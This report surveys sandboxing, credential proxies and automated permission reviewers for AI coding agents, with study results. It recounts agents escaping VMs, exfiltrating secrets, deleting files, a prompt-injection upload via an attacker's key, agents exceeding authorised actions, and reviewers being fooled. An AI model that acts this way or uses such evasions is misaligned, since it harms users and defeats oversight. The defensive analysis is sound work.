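Even a separate kernel can fail to contain an agent. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents built on a model specialised for security work escaped from ordinary VMs through kernel flaws. Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, contained them better but still had vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that researchers escaped from Firecracker through a flaw in the host's kernel. An ordinary coding agent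 is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but a company worried about capable attackers has to keep patching the host as well as the VM.

### Products and tests

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski Security, compares four products: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. nono applies operating-system limits without starting a separate machine. Pillar Security credits it with five layers of restriction but notes that it only works locally. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox put each agent in a microVM with its own kernel. OpenShell, from NVIDIA, sends an agent's requests through a proxy that applies a written policy.

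TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 test of nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two of TNG's own sandboxes. TNG built a fake app with a `.env` file of API keys (tokens that programs use to call a service) and put more fake secrets outside the project folder. It turned off approval prompts and told agents running Claude Opus and Sonnet to try six kinds of attack, including reading the keys, deleting outside files and sending data out. None of the four sandboxes blocked every attack.

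In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent sent the whole `.env` file to an outside host. The host was presumably not on the list of allowed domains, and the connection probably went through because TNG had turned off the prompts that might have stopped it. On Linux, nono could not allow a folder while blocking one file inside it, such as `.env`.

TNG's container did better on these points. It locked down the network and the host's files, and it replaced `.env` with an empty file. However, the agent had administrator rights inside the container and used them to delete the container's file system, though the host was untouched. The deletion shows why a disposable environment helps, since little is lost with it if the work is saved elsewhere. TNG was partly testing its own products, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking.

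### The agent inside or outside the boundary

Most container and VM set-ups enclose the whole agent, so its file tools, MCP servers and hooks run inside the boundary along with its shell commands. This closes the main gaps in Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Anthropic tells developers who skip permission prompts to always enclose the agent this way.

A sandboxed agent may still be able to change its own settings. Anthropic also offers a tool that runs the whole Claude Code process inside an operating-system sandbox, but the process needs to write to some of its configuration folders. Anthropic warns that if the developer hasn't blocked the sensitive paths in those folders, a session can leave behind a hook or permission rule that takes effect outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts.

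Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, keeps the agent outside the sandbox to try to stop it from modifying itself or its surroundings. The agent runs on the developer's Mac, but each command it issues runs in a separate Linux sandbox. Commands there can use only the folders the developer has mounted, as read-only or writable, and have no network access unless the developer allows particular hosts. Willison, who built the tools at the software company Prime Radiant, argues that this boundary is also easier to audit. One of the three prototypes emulates a whole PC inside an ordinary program. All three share a protocol, so each works with Claude Code, Codex or the smaller agent Pi.

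The external design works only if every tool that touches files or runs code goes through the sandbox. Willison's example command for Pi turns off Pi's built-in tools because they would otherwise act directly on the Mac. The software company Listen Labs rejected this design for its Claude-based agent because Anthropic's toolkit runs tools within the agent's process. Listen Labs would have had to disable those tools, write replacements and keep the replacements working through every update. It also expected trouble with sub-agents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task.

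Cowork has used both designs. Its first desktop version ran the entire agent in a VM, and no outside program could grant the agent an exception. But when the VM failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, and left only code execution in the VM. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs there.

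Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the VM still confines the code Claude runs. That is fair for the code, but in local sessions Cowork's file and web tools now run directly on the device, where the application's permission checks limit them instead of the VM. Newer cloud sessions put the loop and the code back in one sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

### Using a credential without holding it

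An agent in a separate environment often still has to log in to something. TNG's container protected its API keys by hiding them, but an app that needs those keys won't work inside the container.

An agent that holds a token can normally use the service and also copy the token for use elsewhere. A proxy outside the sandbox can let the agent use the service without giving it a token to copy. The agent sends its request without the real token, and the proxy adds the token before forwarding the request.

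Anthropic uses this method for Git in Claude Code on the web. Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a login bug on a branch named `fix-login`:

1. Claude edits the code in its cloud VM and runs `git push` to send the change to GitHub, the code-hosting service.
2. The Git program in the VM logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
3. The proxy verifies that credential and checks that the push is going to the right repository and to `fix-login`.
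4. If both are right, the proxy attaches the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub receives an ordinary authorised push and stores the change.

A malicious test script in the VM could steal the limited credential, but that credential is for the proxy, not GitHub, and the proxy keeps the developer's token hidden. The proxy also limits what the agent can do with that token. If the script tried to push to the main branch, the proxy would reject the push at the third step, even if the token allowed it.

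This protection doesn't cover every secret. Anthropic warns that any command Claude runs can read the environment variables a team sets for its cloud sessions, and it tells users not to put API keys in them. Cloud sessions have no dedicated store for secrets.

Other products apply the idea more generally. Willison's proxy adds API keys to requests for particular hosts, a technique called credential replacement. microsandbox gives the sandboxed program a placeholder and substitutes the real value. *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had* (Khan, 2026) describes a run of Docker's version in which an agent worked on a broken deployment for five minutes. The agent made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic's API, yet a search of its environment variables for keys and tokens found none.

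Credential replacement alone is weaker than the Git proxy. It keeps the key secret, but a proxy that adds the key to every request to a host still lets the agent do everything the key allows there.

In NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial, *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the sandbox limits what the agent can do with a GitHub token but doesn't hide the token from it. The user pastes the token into the conversation with Claude Code. The first push still fails because OpenShell's default policy allows only reading from GitHub, and the proxy blocks the request. But the token is now in the sandbox and the transcript, and anyone who copied it out could use it without going through that proxy.

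In Codex cloud, the secrets a team configures are available only during the setup phase. OpenAI removes them before the agent phase begins, so a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal them.

This is simpler than a proxy, but the agent can't use the secrets at all. A test that has to log in to a payment service would fail during the agent phase, while a suitable proxy could let it log in. The setup phase also has both secrets and a network connection, so a malicious install script like the one in the npm example could read the secrets and send them out. If a setup script copied a key into a project file, removing the configured secret might well leave that copy behind.

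Giving credentials a short lifetime offers some protection when they have to be inside the sandbox. Cowork's cloud sandboxes hold only tokens that are tied to the session and expire within hours. The longer-lasting tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services.

### Permitted actions can still do harm

A proxy that checks a push's repository and branch doesn't check its code. If a prompt injection has led Claude to write a back door into the login code, the proxy will forward the push to `fix-login` with a valid token. Restricting pushes to that branch at least leaves time for code review before the change goes live.

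The same problem arises with a broad token. A proxy could have hidden PocketOS's Railway token from the agent, but the deletion would still have gone through unless the proxy also allowed only changes to web domains.

An attack on Cowork exploited a permitted action without using the customer's credential. Cowork's network allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the API with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through to the attacker's account because the domain was approved.

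Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the VM's own session token. The new proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. Anthropic noted that established parts, such as the hypervisor, had held up, while the proxy it had written itself had failed, which is relevant to any company considering building its own credential proxy.

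### A file the compiler may read and the agent may not

Credentials are fairly easy to hide from an agent, because it needs the access a token provides but doesn't need to read the token. Source code can be harder to hide. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes running Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulation program at the University of Iowa. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

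Roy runs the agent in a container with the project folder mounted, and adds permission rules, Claude Code's sandbox and a written instruction file. The agent may see the compiled program and the compiler's ordinary error messages, but not the protected files. The instruction file can state this rule but can't enforce it. The container, permission rules and sandbox can enforce rules, but they can't let the compiler read a file while blocking the agent, because they can't specify which program is reading it. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account.

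Roy listed fifteen ways the agent could get at a protected file and checked which mechanism covered each:

- The container covered none, because the protected files are inside the mounted project.
- The sandbox and the permission rules both covered two.
- The sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one.
- Nothing covered the remaining five.

One of those five is the compiler. The rules block `cat`, the usual command for printing a file, but they have to allow the Fortran compiler, and its `-E` option prints a processed version of the source instead of compiling it. The agent could also retrieve an old copy from Git, run a permitted build target whose recipe prints the file, or get the text through an MCP server or a hook.

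Adding more forbidden commands didn't solve the problem. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added 30 rules but no new command names, because 15 commands already blocked on a protected folder were still allowed on a single protected file. The rules also blocked harmless commands. Of 64 refusals in seven weeks, 54 involved several commands chained together, and the harness refused the whole chain when one command broke a rule. Only four of the 64 were categorized under protected files, a count Roy calls a lower bound.

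The counts come from one author and one deployment, and no second person checked the classification. Roy saw two of the fifteen routes refused in practice and did not run the other thirteen, because any that succeeded would have leaked the real files. Most of the table is therefore based on documentation and reasoning. These limits don't weaken the central finding much, because a rule that names only a path can't distinguish between two programs reading from that path.

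Roy considers a broker similar to the Git proxy. A second user account would hold the protected files and run the build with a recipe the agent can't edit. The agent would name a version of its code and get back a filtered result. A Git proxy's reply doesn't need to include the token, but a compiler's error message may quote the line it rejects, so returning the message could leak some protected code. If the broker returned only pass or fail, the agent would lose the feedback it needs to fix its mistakes.

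Roy's results apply to an ordinary user who doesn't control the host, but a company's administrators have more options. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, can let the compiler open a file while blocking the agent from opening it. That would close several of the fifteen routes, but the compiler could still print the file for the agent, so the company would also need to filter the compiler's output. Roy thinks a broker suits protected files that are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. Roy offers no complete solution for protected files that are still under development, and the compiler route in the Iowa set-up remains open.

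## Who decides when an agent asks to go beyond its limits

A sandbox with no exceptions would block a lot of ordinary work, so products let the agent ask for more access. A careless approval can undo the sandbox's protection, as in the npm example, where approving one connection could have leaked the credentials.

Something has to answer each request. "Nobody" appears twice in the table because a company can leave out the decision in two opposite ways.

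| Who decides | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Reads an approval prompt and allows or refuses the action | Attention fades, and the prompt may not reveal what the command does |
| A fixed rule | Matches the action against patterns written in advance | Cannot judge whether the user wanted the action |
| An automated reviewer | A separate model call allows or blocks the action in place of a person | Makes mistakes, some of which an attacker can provoke |
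| Nobody, and the action runs | Full Access mode in Codex, `bypassPermissions` mode in Claude Code | Little besides the model's own training restrains it |
| Nobody, and the action fails | A sandbox combined with a policy of never asking | Legitimate work fails too |

According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer tells Claude "don't push", Claude Code's reviewer treats the message as a reason to block pushes. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so it can miss the instruction, because the harness may have dropped that message while shortening a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule. The rule applies in every permission mode and doesn't depend on the conversation, but it matches only the command as written.

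### How carefully people answer prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

If 99 prompts in 100 concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful person will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts. But a developer can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so attention probably explains only part of the difference in rejection rates.

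Users give up decisions in advance when they write rules that let commands run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had such a rule for some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing everything that begins with an interpreter such as `python`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, but even in the second case, nearly a quarter of active users had a rule this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

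Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had the same kind of `python` rule. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

A sandbox should help if the problem is the number of permission prompts. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

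For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. The share of users who often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

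Respondents who reviewed code closely were not much more careful with actions. Among the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference well within chance. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents reviewed actions less closely. Of these, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests that still needed their approval.

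These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey panel, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Approving a routine action without close review may also be sensible. Measuring how often people miss danger requires showing them commands already known to be dangerous.

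### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a study through a research vendor and published the result in August 2026. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew it as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

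The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
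| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, having a person check whatever the reviewer allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some testers may not have read the prompt, and others may not have understood it.

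The artificial setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Other features of the study should have made the task easier. People often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic chose commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. It is also unclear how expert the participants were, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart.

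Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured false blocks, but on different data.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it makes the reviewer and published the study to justify turning it on by default. That is a good reason to replicate the study, preferably with developers working in their own repositories. But even a large correction would not close the gap. If developers at work caught three times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would still catch only about 41%. The day after publication, Willison (2026) accepted that the reviewer was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still missed 11%.

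Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is closer to real work, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks.

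### Claude Code's two-stage reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a reviewer. The harness first applies the user's permission rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without review. It sends the remaining actions, including most shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer. When auto mode starts, it suspends broad allow rules such as those for `python`, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review.

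Anthropic describes two stages of review. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer. The action runs if the model allows it. If the model flags it, a second stage receives the same material, reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

In both stages, the reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also gets the project's standing instructions, but not read-only lookups such as file searches. The harness removes the agent's own explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's planted text would most likely appear. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

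Withholding this material can leave the reviewer without evidence it needs. If the agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job through a proper search or made the name up. Anthropic accepts this drawback, and says that adding the withheld text made the reviewer perform worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions.

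If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer prompts again.

Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (the false-positive rate) in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions described earlier (the false-negative rate), or about nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

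In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The reviewer would treat the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

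### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. The number 10 is an assumption and may well be too high for ordinary work. If Anthropic's measured rates apply, the expected results are:

| Decider | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and everything runs | 10 | 0 |
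| First stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person as alert as Anthropic's testers | 8.6 | Unknown |

With both stages together, we expect 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 missed dangerous actions and 9,990 × 0.004, or about 40, false blocks. Compared with using only the first stage, adding the second prevents about 809 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action.

The reviewer would block about 48 actions, only eight of them dangerous. Since most blocks would be mistaken, developers might get into the habit of overriding them. Anthropic says most false blocks require only a single retry, since Claude generally finds another way. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

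With an average of 1.7 misses, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is about 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰), if each miss is independent. With one dangerous action instead of ten, the chance falls to 17%, while the number of false blocks stays at about 40. The damage from a miss depends on what else limits the agent, such as a sandbox or a token with narrow permissions.

### Where the reviewer does worse

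The 17% rate comes from actions that Anthropic employees happened to encounter. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on servers and deployments. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. These requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

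Much of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. Claude Code allowed 36.8% of the actions without review because they were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records the system's state. Even among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

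This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues say, because they deliberately chose hard cases. But it means a company can't apply one error rate to all its work. If the ten dangerous actions in the example came from vague requests to clean up servers, about eight might get through. The study dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a Git command would discard unsaved work.

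More context still doesn't reveal what a script will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and recompile a program. The instructions behind `make clean` delete a build folder in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

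On 682 tasks with a possible harmful outcome, agents caused harm in 19.7% with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks where a tool secretly destroyed a file, the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%. Both improvements are small. The tests used Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's own models, so they were a test of auto mode's design more than of the product Anthropic ships.

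Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and gives a model a short report. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. The researchers made a harmless version of each hidden-harm task, and Caper blocked only 1% of these. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of them, apparently because it tended to block commands it couldn't inspect.

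Caper combines an enforced limit with a model's judgement, which may be its most useful feature. Like Sandlock, it can't undo a network request, so network access has to be off or routed through a controlled proxy during the trial run. A hostile script could also detect the trial and delay its harmful actions until later, and Caper's evaluation did not include such scripts.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

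Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, on a two-week trial of the reviewer. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested it on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

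Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whole agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against every model, with planted instructions meant to cause harms such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Latest Claude models, `bypassPermissions` mode | 0.09% on average |
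| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The zero is weaker evidence for Claude Code's reviewer than it seems. Claude resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer, so there were almost none left for it to stop. Codex's reviewer apparently made a bigger difference, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds, though from a much higher starting point.

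The comparison between companies also needs some caution. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. The 720 attempts repeat only 72 scenarios, so a company facing a new kind of attack cannot infer much from zero successes.

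Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that a project's own instructions told the agent to run. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past the reviewer, and that Anthropic replied that it was a best-effort feature and that the real boundary was operating-system isolation and network control.

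### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent answers approval requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the mode works alongside a sandbox that is already on. The main agent works inside the sandbox without review, and asks for approval when it needs to run a command outside, connect to a blocked site or edit a file elsewhere. The sandbox's limits stay the same for everything else.

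The second agent receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which normally includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The tool results may help it establish where a job name came from, which Claude Code's reviewer can't do, but they also expose the second agent to any text an attacker has planted in them.

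When the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result another way. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. The current turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

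- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Three interruptions is 1/240 of that number, which matches OpenAI's statement that people have to step in roughly 200 times less often.

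The snapshot measures convenience much better than safety. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or how many of the 7 denials were mistakes. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. But users approve nearly everything, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the reviewer was right.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's rate was 17%, but this doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected real ones. Codex's reviewer also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though OpenAI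 says most of the additional misses were not very serious.

Auto-review also does not review the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. An agent could delete uncommitted work in the project folder without crossing the sandbox boundary. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached its reviewer.

### The default for enterprise customers

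Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 14, it became the default on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at that point, and companies that remember the August announcement may wrongly think they still do.

That has changed. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283. The same applies to customers who get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. There are several exceptions:

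- Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts.
- Sessions with a model that auto mode doesn't support also start in Manual mode.
- An existing setting for another starting mode usually stays in force.
- From version 2.1.302, runs without a user present start in Manual mode and refuse anything that would need approval, unless the company has set another way to approve it.

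Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a company that hasn't changed its settings relies mainly on a model's judgement to stop a dangerous shell command.

### Fixed limits or model judgement

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In March 2026, Willison was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection, because the same model can give different answers, and he wanted a strong sandbox by default. By November, he thought that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers appeared to work well, but he still preferred protection that "doesn't depend on any model's judgment". Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's position as a compromise that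 gives up some predictability to handle cases that fixed rules can't express. They also say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

Part of the disagreement is about which distinctions a fixed limit can make. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A list of allowed domains can't separate that role from a narrower one, because both involve the same cloud provider. The reviewer blocked the action because it didn't match the request. A token that could grant only billing access would also have stopped it, without any judgement, but someone would have had to create that token in advance, which is the maintenance Anthropic means.

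Accidents and attacks also require different evidence. If a reviewer catches 83% of an agent's accidental overreach, the company should have far fewer accidents. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so an average over past cases is much less reassuring about attacks. Willison worries more about attackers, while Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes. Neither reviewer fully protects against a model that hides its aims. OpenAI warns that such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

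Willison's argument is strongest for companies that use several models. Auto mode and Auto-review belong to particular products, and smaller or cheaper models make more mistakes and are more likely to follow planted instructions. A sandbox enforces the same limits on every model.

A sandbox and a reviewer work well together. When Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode are both on, Claude has to name the sites that a command needs. The reviewer judges the sites and the command together. The proxy then allows access only to the approved sites, and only for that command. The evidence favours enforcing a boundary first and using a reviewer for exceptions, because the boundary limits the damage from the reviewer's mistakes. OpenAI's documentation similarly advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

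Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Because people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study, that advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare and give the reviewer something to check. In the survey of 203 users, those who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review. The survey can't show that inspecting the changes made them more careful, but a list of the files or records that a command will alter gives a reviewer much more to check than the command alone.

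## What a skill is and how to write a safe one

Approval prompts and automated reviewers deal with actions an agent has already proposed. A company can also influence what the agent proposes by giving it a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions describing how the company's staff do a particular job.

Anthropic announced its skill format, Agent Skills, in October 2025, and it is now an open standard that several companies' agents support. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) mentions hundreds of skills in active use inside the company. Carefully written skills seem to help. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points.

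### The folder and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields at the top of the file: a name, and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary text, with no set structure. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and files such as templates.

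The agent loads all this in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model the name and description of every available skill. This takes about 100 text tokens (word fragments) per skill.
2. When a request matches a description, or the user types the skill's name, the agent loads the rest of `SKILL.md`. The specification recommends keeping this under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens reference documents and runs scripts only when the task needs them.

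Staged loading lets a company install many skills without filling the model's working memory, but it affects safety because the model may run code it has never read. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that when Claude runs a skill's script, only the output enters the conversation. If the model hasn't read the script, it relies on the description in `SKILL.md`.

The harness can also drop a safety instruction to save space. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default limits the list of skills to 1% of the text the model can handle at once. If the list is too long, the harness removes descriptions, starting with those of the least-used skills, so a skill for rare emergencies could easily be among the first to lose its description. When the harness shortens a long session, it may drop older loaded skills entirely and keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each of the others, so authors should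 put their most important rules near the top.

### Rule files, tools, MCP servers and plugins

People often confuse skills with other things that extend an agent.

| | What it is | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder that loads when a task calls for it | Knowledge of how to do a job, sometimes with scripts |
| Repository rule file | A text file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that normally loads in every session on a project | Standing facts and conventions |
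| Tool | One kind of action that the model can request | The ability to take that action |
| MCP server | A separate program that the agent connects to | Tools or data, often from another system |
| Plugin | A package that people install | Any mix of skills, hooks, MCP servers and helper agents |

Anthropic suggests moving a section of a rule file into a skill once that section has grown from a fact into a procedure. An MCP server might let an agent query the billing database, while a skill gives the agent instructions for choosing the correct row. In one of Anthropic's examples, the correct row in a subscriptions table is the one with the highest version number, not the one with the newest date.

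The difference between a skill and a plugin matters most for security, because someone who installs a plugin for one useful skill may also get an MCP server that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox.

### "Do not change production"

The line "do not change production" in a skill protects the live database only if the agent loads the skill, keeps the line in its context, identifies the database as live and applies the instruction.

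Any of these can fail. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* gives an example in which Claude wrote a query for a sales report but forgot to exclude test accounts, even though the skill included that rule. The guide suggests making such a rule more prominent, or writing "MUST filter" instead of "always filter". Stronger wording probably makes lapses rarer but cannot prevent them all. It would also have done little in the July 2026 case where Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one.

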